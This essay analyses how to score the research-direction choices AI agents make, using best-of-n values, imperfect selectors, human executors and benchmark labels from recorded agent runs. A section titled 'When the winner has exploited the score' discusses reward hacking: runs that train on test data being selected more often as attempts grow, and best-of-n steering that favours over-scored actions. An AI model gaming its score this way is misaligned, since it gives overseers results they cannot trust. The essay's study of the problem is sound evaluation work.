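Suppose for now that the selector always recognises a valid result. With an execution rate of p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Multiplying this by what each direction is worth gives that direction's value for the original agent, which completes tuning (A) 90% of the time and the new component (B) 10% of the time.

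| Attempts | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 5.70 |

The ranking reverses at the third attempt. Extra attempts can add at most 0.2 to A's value, because A nearly always works, but they can add up to 9 to B's. As n grows, the values approach the directions' full worth, which is 2 for A and 10 for B.

The exception is a direction with an execution rate of 0, whose value stays at 0 for every n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return something the agent could have produced in a single run. It raises the measured value of work that the agent seldom completes, but not of work that it can't do at all.

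These values are correct only for a branch that will get n attempts. If an agent chooses B because of its three-attempt value but then gets only one attempt, the expected value is 1.0 instead of 1.8.

### Which differences grow and which disappear

As with the best-of-K prover described earlier, extra attempts never change the order of two directions with the same worth, but they change the gap between them. With eight attempts, success rates of 0.02 and 0.05 become 0.15 and 0.34, so the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.19. Rates of 0.6 and 0.8 both rise above 0.999, so the gap nearly disappears.

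Counting the best of n attempts multiplies a small difference in p by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 8, this enlarges the difference only when p is below about 0.26 and shrinks it when p is higher. No single n therefore suits both easy and hard forks, just as no single reference agent does.

A larger gap doesn't mean the rollouts contain more information. If one direction succeeds in seven of eight rollouts and another in one of eight, their best results are the same and only their averages differ. It's better to keep every score and calculate the best-of-n value afterwards. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by averaging the best score over every possible subset of n runs from a larger pool, which gives a value for every n up to the pool's size. For five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1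 for two and 9 for all five.

### Average success rates are misleading

The execution rate in the formula is the rate at this particular fork. Using an average over many forks makes the answer too high, because some of them may be hopeless. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries. Using each problem's own solve rate gives an average chance of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

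The same mistake could reverse a research ranking. Suppose B's execution rate of 0.1 is an average over ten components, of which the agent can always build one and never the other nine. Three attempts at each component then succeed no more often than one attempt, so B's average value stays at 1.0 instead of rising to 2.71. A remains the better choice unless the agent knows which component it can build.

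### Graded results and the value of spread

Research results usually vary in quality as well as in whether they are valid. If a direction's results follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n is

m + σ · aₙ

where aₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight.

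Suppose a safe direction has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a risky one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. With one attempt, the safe direction is better by 1 on average. With two, the expected best is slightly higher for the risky direction, at 2.13 against 2.11. With eight, it is 3.85 against 2.28.

Most of this benefit comes from the early attempts. Going from 8 attempts to 100 raises aₙ only from 1.42 to 2.51. Wang and colleagues gave agents built on Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including graphics-processor code, formal proofs and machine learning. Fifty attempts produced between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 attempts did.

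They also found that the formula for normally distributed results overestimates the best of many attempts when a lot of runs fail or when results pile up below a ceiling. Option A has both problems. Its results are either 0 or 2, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the formula gives it a best-of-8 value of 2.65, which is above its maximum of 2.

Crediting a research direction for the spread of its results makes sense when the team can keep the best result and discard the rest. For example, fast code or a finished proof is just as useful however many attempts came before it. Crediting spread makes less sense when failures do lasting damage or when the spread comes from measurement error.

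A model's final loss, for example, varies with the random seed, and the luckiest of eight seeds isn't a better design. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the real differences in quality between attempts and σ_m that of the measurement noise, and assume that both are normal and independent. The winner's apparent and actual quality are then, on average,

apparent: m + aₙ · √(σ_r² + σ_m²)

actual: m + aₙ · σ_r² / √(σ_r² + σ_m²)

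If the risky direction's spread is all noise, its best of eight still appears to be worth 3.85 but is worth 1. If noise accounts for half the variance, the winner is worth 2.42, which is more than the safe direction's 2.28 if that direction's spread is real. Measuring the winner again with fresh seeds and reporting only the new score removes the inflation. This takes much less time than another full attempt if most of the original time went into developing the design.

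### Hard and soft labels

Researchers who train process reward models make the same choice between the average and the best when they turn K completions from a step into a label. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual formulas. The *soft label* is the average, or the share of completions that reach the right answer, and it estimates p, the value of a single continuation. The *hard label* is the maximum, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so it estimates the best-of-K value.

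In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label using eight completions per step. In their first trial, models trained on either kind averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, well below the 56.5 of a model trained on human labels. They then labelled 3 million samples and kept only the half where a language-model judge agreed with the completions about where the error was. Hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data, both for finding errors and for choosing among eight solutions. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion before accepting a step, and the results got worse as the threshold rose.

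They reason that a step is either correct or not, whatever happens later. A correct step in a hard problem might get a soft label of 0.1, which trains the model to treat it as almost certainly wrong. They add that an average over only eight completions is a crude estimate. Others still prefer soft labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses them because they preserve uncertainty, so an estimate near 0.5 has less influence on training than one near 0 or 1.

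Hard labels are still wrong about a third of the time. Xie and colleagues generated completions with seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the resulting labels agreed with human labels 61% to 67% of the time. The largest model did no better than the smallest. Agreement rose to between 67% and 69% when a language model read the successful completions and discounted any in which a later step explicitly corrected the one being labelled. An evaluator could do the same in research, so that a rollout of the dead end C wouldn't count in C's favour if it succeeded only because the agent gave up on C and built B.

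The result in favour of hard labels probably doesn't carry over to research decisions, which aren't simply right or wrong. A hard label shows whether the agent can complete a direction at all, but it is the same for one success in eight attempts as for eight.

### When the selector makes mistakes

A real selector may be a set of tests, a validation score or a language-model judge, and it will sometimes accept a failed result. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a selector that picks at random among the results it accepts. If it accepts a valid result with probability t and a failed one with probability f, it picks a valid result with probability

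(t·p / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = t·p + f·(1 − p)

The first factor is the share of accepted results that are valid, and the second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one result. Extra attempts raise only the second factor, so the success rate cannot exceed t·p/s.

An imperfect selector lowers the value of difficult directions most, because they produce more failures for it to accept. Suppose the selector accepts every valid result and 5% of failed ones. Then 0.6% of the results it accepts on A are failures, compared with 31% on B. With eight attempts, B is worth 4.93 instead of 5.70, and no number of attempts can raise its value above 6.90. If the selector accepts half of the failed results, B's limit is 1.82, and A is better for any number of attempts.

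These figures depend on someone later finding out whether the selected result is valid. If the evaluator uses the same faulty check to select results and to score them, each false acceptance counts as a success, and B appears to be worth 7.14 with eight attempts. The evaluator then overrates B, although the real problem is that the selector picks too many failures. A final test that plays no part in the selection prevents this.

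Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with coding models. Each model kept writing solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether that solution was correct. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

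Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if submitting a wrong solution does harm. When the harm from a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts were free. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

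Iyengar's later results on weak and strong models are compatible with the earlier finding, though they seem at first to contradict it. On one of the same benchmarks, the share of *wrong* solutions that passed the ordinary tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But strong models write far fewer wrong solutions, so a smaller share of their passing solutions can be wrong. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at those pass rates about 3% of the strong model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. An evaluator who changes the agent therefore has to measure the selector's error rate again.

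Asking more judges doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using nine judge calls instead of one changed the success rate on those problems by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls raised it by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

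### When the winner has exploited the score

Selecting the best attempt is riskier when an agent can get a high score without doing good work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose that in 1% of runs the agent accidentally trains on the test data and gets the highest possible score. Such a run will be selected whenever it occurs, which is 8% of the time with eight attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. The risk grows with the number of attempts even if the agent intends none of this and its error rate stays at 1%.

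The same pattern occurs when a model predicts the scores. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly. Earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that combining several scoring models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

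The true quality of the winner can therefore rise with n and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which quality has at most one turning point, so that once it starts to fall, further attempts only make it worse. An evaluator can look for the turning point by scoring the winners at several values of n with a more careful check than the selector uses.

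### Several attempts or one longer one

B's rise from 1.0 to 5.70 takes eight attempts, which together use eight times the budget of one. A fair comparison would give a single attempt the same total budget.

Suppose the team has three days. Three one-day attempts complete B 27.1% of the time, so one three-day attempt is better if its execution rate is higher than that. If the team has only one day, it could make three eight-hour attempts. For B, these match the full-day execution rate of 0.1 if each succeeds 3.5% of the time, about a third of the full-day rate. For A, each would have to succeed 54% of the time, or 60% of the full-day rate. Splitting the budget is therefore easier to justify for a direction that seldom works, unless the work can't be done in eight hours.

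*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent spending the whole budget with the best result from four separate agents spending a quarter each. It used 13 long research and engineering tasks, including breaking a cipher, locating a source of groundwater pollution and designing a small image classifier. With each task scored from 0 to 1, the single run averaged 0.47 and the best of four averaged 0.54. The best of four had the higher mean on nine tasks, the single run on three, and they tied on one. The single run's clearest win was on the cipher task, where it scored 155.3 against 141.1 on the task's own scale.

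Splitting the budget helped because agents tended to settle on one approach early and keep refining it. On one task, eight independent runs levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and much more computation didn't close the gaps. Starting a new run gave the agent a chance to begin with a better approach, instead of more time on its first one.

Cai and colleagues did better still by selecting during the work instead of only at the end. Their method starts with four agents and continues from the best one. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, it starts four new branches from the current files, without the conversation history, and continues from the best of those. This scored 0.78 with the same total budget. On 11 of the tasks, branching alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.57, clearing the history alone raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.71. An agent can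 therefore do better with n budgets than by making n separate attempts, so best-of-n values may understate what a direction is worth to a team that would use its budget this way.

Attempts that share what they learn can also do better than separate ones. Wang and colleagues compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten whose members posted notes to one another. The best team beat the best single agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it did worse than the ten small teams on all of them.

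Longer runs help more in some settings than in others. On a graph node classification task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling the time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so two short attempts were better than one long one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced agents to keep working until they had used a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, partly because they lost correct answers they had found with smaller budgets. However, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a machine-learning engineering agent improved steadily with more time.

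That agent's results after the same number of hours also differed a lot depending on how much time it was told it had. It seems to have planned its work around the deadline. To measure the value of an eight-hour attempt, an evaluator therefore has to run one separately rather than stop a 24-hour run after eight hours.

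## When people carry out the chosen direction

Extra attempts don't help with a direction the agent can't complete at all. A competent researcher may be able to complete it, so an evaluator can also give the chosen direction to people and score what they produce. The continuation policy μ is then a researcher or a team.

The branch value now depends on people's execution limits instead of the agent's. Suppose a researcher with two weeks completes tuning (A) 95% of the time and the new component (B) half the time. A's branch value is then 1.9 and B's is 5.0, so B ranks first, whereas the original agent's rollouts put A first. If the researcher has only one day, as the agent did, they may never finish B, in which case its value drops to 0. An agent writes code faster than a person and works through the night, so it gets more done in a day. People may also do worse than an agent at some directions,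 such as running and recording 300 small experiments in the same way.

### How people executed ideas from people and from a model

Si, Hashimoto and Yang ran the first large experiment of this kind in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They took the ideas from their earlier study, in which researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed projects in natural language processing. The ideas covered seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias. All were new ways to prompt language models, meant to be feasible within three months.

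Each executor named the topics they wanted to work on and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. This let people work within their expertise but stopped them from picking the better ideas. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 working on human ideas and 24 on the model's. One person left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons.

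The executors had published an average of about 15 papers each. They had three months and worked for an average of 103 hours. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method, and they had to list every change so that the researchers could check it. They made an average of 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per model idea. Each executor submitted the code and a paper of at least four pages.

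Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without knowing where the ideas came from. They also rated how faithfully each paper followed the original outline, and the average was 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for the model's. Code quality was 3.58 out of 5 for both, so executors seem to have treated the two kinds of idea equally well.

### How the scores moved

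Reviewers from a similar pool had scored the same ideas in the earlier study, before anyone carried them out. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

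The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished papers. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. If reviewers are stricter with finished papers than with proposals, that should lower both groups' scores alike, so it doesn't explain why the model's ideas fell further.

The human ideas' final lead is less certain. None of the final differences was significant when the researchers counted each idea as one data point. Most became significant when they counted every review separately, but four reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about an idea, because they all judge one executor's work.

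The executors' changes explain little of the fall. They replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the model's ideas and in none of the human ones. One of the six had excited the first reviewers because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. But the result was the same when the researchers left out all six ideas.

A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish *if* the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. They also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked.

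### Rating a direction before anyone carries it out

The early ratings poorly predicted how ideas would be rated after execution. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For the excitement ratings of the model's ideas, it was −0.32.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With so few ideas, the 95% confidence intervals for the two overall correlations run from about −0.3 to 0.6 and from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. If half the variation in each set of scores came from noise, the correlation would be only 0.5 even if the rater's underlying judgment of the ideas were perfect. The study is good evidence that early ratings were too generous to the model's ideas as a group, but it doesn't show how well a rater can pick the better of two directions, which is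 the task at a fork.

The study also can't show what happens at forks in the middle of a project. Every executor started from a written proposal, with no inherited code, earlier results or partly spent budget. None was assigned a direction such as whether to rerun a surprising experiment. No two executors started from the same state with different options, so the study gives no branch values for a pair of alternatives. All the ideas concerned prompting, so none was like option B, where the difficulty of the code determines the result.

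### Other research that people and agents shared

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared agents with people by giving the agents the research questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model calls. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

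The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and ended with weak negative results. This suggests that similar directions were worth more when people pursued them, but the comparison isn't fair to the agents. The human authors had months instead of days. Kirgis and colleagues also chose high-quality papers, so the comparison leaves out any similar projects that people abandoned. And the reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach.

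In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) had the same laboratory test ideas from an AI and from a scientist. They asked AI co-scientist, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0, which proteins a treatment for liver scarring should target. It suggested three, and one of the scientists chose two others from the literature. The laboratory tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, and drugs against the scientist's two did not.

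Five targets are too few to compare the AI with the scientist. If exactly two of the five work and neither source is better at finding them, both will be among the AI's three in 30% of cases. The laboratory also tried three drugs against one of the AI's targets but only one against each of the scientist's, so a good target could have failed because its drug was poor. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, experts selected three of the system's top-ranked hypotheses before the tests, so the result measures the system's proposals after experts had filtered them.

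Sometimes people do the physical work while the model keeps making the decisions. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how scientists carried out each protocol and returned the results, and GPT-5 then proposed the next one. OpenAI reports a 79-fold gain in efficiency. An early proposal's value here is close to its value under self-continuation, because it still depends on GPT-5 interpreting the results and choosing well afterwards.

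In another project, on the cost of making proteins, OpenAI used a robotic laboratory and had software reject any experiment that the robots couldn't physically run. Using robots removes the differences between the people who carry out experiments, but an experiment that only a skilled technician could do gets a value of 0.

People have also finished research that an agent began. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that researchers used to extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. The researchers then checked the results thoroughly and edited the manuscript, which the conference ALIFE 2026 accepted. Since nobody finished an alternative direction in the same way, the acceptance doesn't show how much the choice of direction contributed.

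### Why one executor per branch isn't enough

Suppose that B is truly 1 point better than A on the ten-point review scale. Differences in skill between executors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and luck and disagreement among reviewers add another 1 point. If one person carries out A and an unrelated person carries out B, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 · 1.5² + 2 · 1²) = 2.55

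That is more than twice the real gap, so A comes out ahead 35% of the time.

The evaluator can instead find two people of similar skill and toss a coin to decide who gets which branch. If ρ is the correlation between the skills of the two people in a pair, the standard deviation becomes

√(2 · 1.5² · (1 − ρ) + 2 · 1²)

The last column gives the number of pairs that brings the standard error down to half the gap.

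| Executors | Standard deviation | Chance that A comes out ahead | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 2.55 | 35% | 26 |
| Well matched (ρ = 0.8) | 1.70 | 28% | 12 |
| Perfectly matched (ρ = 1) | 1.41 | 24% | 8 |

Matching more than halves the number of people needed, but a single pair is still unreliable even if the match is perfect.

The standard deviations in this example are invented, and *The Ideation-Execution Gap* can't provide real ones because only one person carried out each idea. Differences between people can be large. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code repository's own maintainers to fix the same issues, at least partly because they didn't know the code. A researcher who takes over an agent's half-finished project is also new to the work, so the earlier handoff controls matter for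 people too.

Random assignment alone leaves noticeable differences between small groups. The people who received the model's ideas had a median of 11 papers, against 5 for the others, and knew their topics slightly better. They also worked 19 fewer hours on average. An evaluator can match people on publications, knowledge of the topic and results on a short trial task. But hours worked may depend on the direction itself, since an idea that fails early leaves less to do. Correcting for hours could therefore remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

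Two equally skilled people can suit different branches. Someone who has built components like those in branch B has an advantage on B but not on A. Having the same person carry out both branches avoids this problem, but that person learns from the first branch and may lose interest in the second. If half the people start with A and half with B, the learning effect cancels out as long as it is equally large in both orders.

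### Executors who repair or replace the idea

People who continue a branch can also rescue it, often without noticing, because an expert who sees a mistake in a plan will usually correct it. *Position* (2026), a paper on research teams that include agents, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro drafted a paper on a minor result in complexity theory. The human expert pointed out relevant earlier work that the draft had missed and corrected a false assumption in one of the proofs. Without that help, the work would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. An evaluator who scored only the finished paper would credit Gemini's plan with the expert's corrections.

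Much smaller interventions can matter too. *Pando* (2026) includes a log of all 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. After 21 experiments with small changes made no progress, the researchers told the agent to "try more radical approaches", which led directly to one of the run's nine breakthroughs. The agent worked out the approach itself, but it might have continued with small changes without that message. A log of interventions should therefore include general encouragement as well as technical corrections.

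Whether executors should be free to change the plan depends on what the score is for. A team that wants to forecast its own results should let executors adapt the plan as they normally would. An evaluator who wants to judge the direction as proposed needs restrictions like those in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. There, the researchers ended one project because the idea was so vague that the executor had to invent the method. This kept the executor's own ideas out of the scores, but it also removed a proposal that had failed for a relevant reason. Reporting such cases separately would keep that information.

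A staged approach can score both the direction as proposed and what the team makes of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses one for the opposite case, in which agents continue from ideas written by people. The agent first implements the human idea faithfully and measures it, then tries to improve it. It may switch to a different mechanism only if that clearly does better after a fair test of the original. If people carry out the direction, the work could likewise be scored after the faithful version and again at the end.

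### Hiding who proposed a direction

Executors may work harder on an idea if they think a colleague proposed it, and reviewers may be harsher if they think an AI did. Removing names helps but may not be enough, because the text may still show whether AI was used. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, some working with AI and some without. In about two-thirds of cases, a classifier correctly identified from the proposed methods whether a team had worked with AI, compared with about half for guessing. Human reviewers gave the two groups similar scores, but GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals higher. The groups shared only one of the 20 research questions, so differences between questions may have affected these comparisons.

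*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) took more careful precautions. It compared one human and three AI proposals for each of eight projects. It used the same one-page template for all of them, corrected the grammar of the human ones, and asked reviewers to guess who had written each proposal. The guesses can be used to check whether the template and corrections hid who wrote the proposals.

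At a fork, both options may come from the same agent, so the evaluator mainly needs to hide from the executor which one the agent chose. The full transcript reveals the choice and may also influence how the executor thinks about the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that people who check an agent's work may adopt its framing instead of testing it independently. A neutral summary hides the choice but may leave out information the executor needs. One compromise is to provide the code, the raw results, and a description of each option in the same format and length.

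### Cost and delay

The executors in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, not counting compute and review. At that rate, the 26 unrelated pairs in the example would cost about $138,000 for a single fork, and the 12 well-matched pairs about $64,000. Experienced specialists can cost much more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* paid people $150 an hour, while model calls for one of its agents cost about $4 an hour.

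A score that takes three months also arrives too late to guide the run it came from. Human continuation is more practical as an occasional check. People carry out both branches at a few saved forks, and the evaluator checks whether using a cheaper continuation policy leads to the same ranking of the branches.

### Why "a person" is no longer a fixed standard

Researchers increasingly work with AI agents, so a human continuation policy now often includes one. When it does, the policy's execution rates change with every new model. Suppose a coding agent raises the researcher's execution rate on direction B from 0.5 to 0.8 and barely changes the rate on A. B's value rises from 5.0 to 8.0, so benchmark scores from before the change aren't comparable with scores from after it.

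People may not accept a ban on AI, even though it would seem to restore the old standard. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, began an experiment with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. As METR (2026) reports, more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

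In METR's first study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Ten of them returned for the second study and took 18% less time with AI, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new estimate unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data are the ones AI helps most. A research evaluator who bans AI would have the same selection problem, and would measure what a direction is worth to the unusual researchers who agree to work without AI.

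If the evaluator lets people use AI, the description of μ has to cover the AI assistant as well as the person. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so even a complete description may not be enough to repeat the test. Repeating a few old forks with each new set of tools would show how much the standard has changed.

An AI assistant can also bring back the limits that human continuation was meant to remove. If the researcher relies on the same model as the agent under test, and that model can't write B's code, B may again score close to 0 unless the researcher writes the code by hand.

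## Separating the choice from the quality of the later work

The branch value depends on both the worth of the direction and how well the agent or person who carries on from the fork does the later work. Evaluators have tried to keep the later work out of the score by comparing runs that already exist, asking a judge who knows how the work turned out, or giving all the work to one fixed executor. The continuation policy still affects the score in each case, though its effect is easier to overlook.

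### Labels from recorded runs

Agents have produced thousands of recorded runs, some of which contain unplanned comparisons. Pan and colleagues used such records to build Taste-Bench, a set of 502 questions about decision forks, 390 from software tasks and 112 from AI research tasks.

Some of the forks are *parallel*, meaning that two attempts at the same task took different directions from an equivalent position, and one passed while the other failed. The other 330 are *detours*, where a single agent took one direction, hit an observable failure, and then completed the task another way. GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, located the forks and wrote a neutral description of both directions. The right answer is the direction that led to the better result.

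A model taking the test reads the task, the transcript up to the fork and the two descriptions, then picks one. It does none of the later work, so poor coding can't lower its score. Each question appears twice with the options swapped and counts as correct only if both answers are right, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, again GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. It scored 65.2% when each answer was counted separately, compared with 50% for guessing.

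### The recorded agent is still the continuation policy

The recorded agents, not the tested model, did the later work, and their results determine the right answers. Each parallel label is based on one rollout per branch, with the recorded agent as μ.

One question concerns a language model with corrupted embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. An agent could either retrain them or rescale them. Retraining brought the loss down to 7.38 and rescaling only to 10.15, so retraining is the right answer. But earlier attempts at such training had timed out, according to the transcript before the fork. If the retraining had timed out too, rescaling would probably have been the right answer.

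In the running example, suppose a valid result counts as a pass, and the original agent attempts both tuning (A) and the new component (B). A passes and B fails in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such pairs, while the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Comparing parallel forks from this agent would therefore label A as the better direction 81 times as often as B. With the stronger agent, the two figures are 28.5% and 3.5%, so the labels still favour A by about eight to one, even though B is worth 7.0 and A only 1.9. Pairing a pass with a fail compares how often the directions succeed and ignores how much a success is worth. If the pass mark were a score of 5, only B could pass, and every label would favour B.

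The research runs came from DeepSeek V3 and four Claude models, none newer than Claude Opus 4. All five are much older than the models that Pan and colleagues tested. A newer model could be marked down for choosing a direction that it would complete easily but the recorded agent could not. In 13 of the 124 parallel software forks, GPT-5.5 carried on from one direction and GPT-5.4 from the other, so part of the difference in results may come from the agents.

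In a detour, the agent starts on the second direction only after failing at the first, and it may have learned something from the failure. The two directions therefore don't start from the same state, and the abandoned one gets no credit for whatever the agent learned from it.

### What the filters remove

Pan and colleagues tried to remove cases in which execution decided the outcome. They told the generator to reject a parallel fork if the difference came mostly from a typo, a crash, luck, a missing dependency or "generic execution quality". The generator proposed 4,657 candidate forks, of which 1,809 met its full list of requirements. Four other language models then judged the questions and removed 1,080 that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, and another 227 whose labels they didn't all confirm after reading the full record.

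The rule against execution failures makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it may also remove difficult directions that failed only in execution. If the original agent fails at B because of a bug, the rule excludes the fork. If the failure looks like a flaw in the approach, the fork stays in with A as the right answer. B is the right answer only in the rare pair where B works and A doesn't. A benchmark built from this agent's runs would therefore contain few forks like this one, and most of those would have A as the right answer.

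The judges removed one question in which the choice was hard to separate from the quality of the later work. The task was to fool an image classifier on 1,000 images by changing as few pixels as possible. A combination of several attacks, changing three pixels, had succeeded on 80% of a sample, while a one-pixel attack had managed 43%. The one-pixel attack was labelled the better choice because the combination later timed out on the full set. The judges didn't confirm that label, and the task stated no time limit. Removing the question avoids a doubtful label, but it also removes a case where a promising direction needed a better executor.

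Unanimous agreement among the judges also confirms only that the label matches the record, not that the choice caused the difference in outcome. The judges were asked which option produced the better outcome, and they were shown whether each had passed and its score. Two human reviewers came closer to testing whether the choice mattered, because after reading summaries of what happened, they could answer that neither decision was better or that the choice didn't explain the outcome. They gave a clear preference in 172 of 200 judgments and agreed with the label in 170 of those. But they too saw only what the recorded agents had achieved.

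### Forks that need later work to settle

For 377 of the 502 questions, a model rater found enough evidence in the transcript to justify the right answer. These questions test whether a model can read a situation correctly, which is part of good judgment. But the value of a choice like B depends on work that nobody has done yet, and only 69 questions needed a completed check or more substantial later work to settle the answer. Average accuracy was 62.3% on questions where a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% on these 69.

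The best models don't guess at random, although Pan and colleagues describe 21.0% as near random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions. A model this consistent but unable to tell which direction is better should score about 45%, since half of its consistent answers would be right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 21.7% on the 69 hard forks. If it was as consistent there as elsewhere, it chose the losing direction about three times as often as the winning one.

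One explanation is that the models tend to choose directions that look good but turn out badly. The filter for obvious wording would strengthen this pattern, because it removes questions where the better direction sounds better to every judge. Another explanation is that the models sometimes choose the direction with more potential, but the recorded agent couldn't complete it. Running both directions again with a stronger agent would help tell these explanations apart.

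In one experiment, Pan and colleagues tested the labels with a different agent, Qwen3.6-27B, on 41 software tasks. They gave it written advice naming the direction to take and the one to avoid at each known fork. The agent solved 14.6% of the tasks without advice and 39.0% with advice that followed the labels. The forks came from runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so directions that worked for those models also helped a different one. But the advice also describes part of a working solution. Giving the agent descriptions of both directions without recommending either would show how much of the gain comes from the recommendation.

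### A judge who knows how the work turned out

A *hindsight judge* is a person or model that rates a decision after seeing how the recorded work turned out. Such a judge can also rate a step that nobody took, even though that step has no recorded results.

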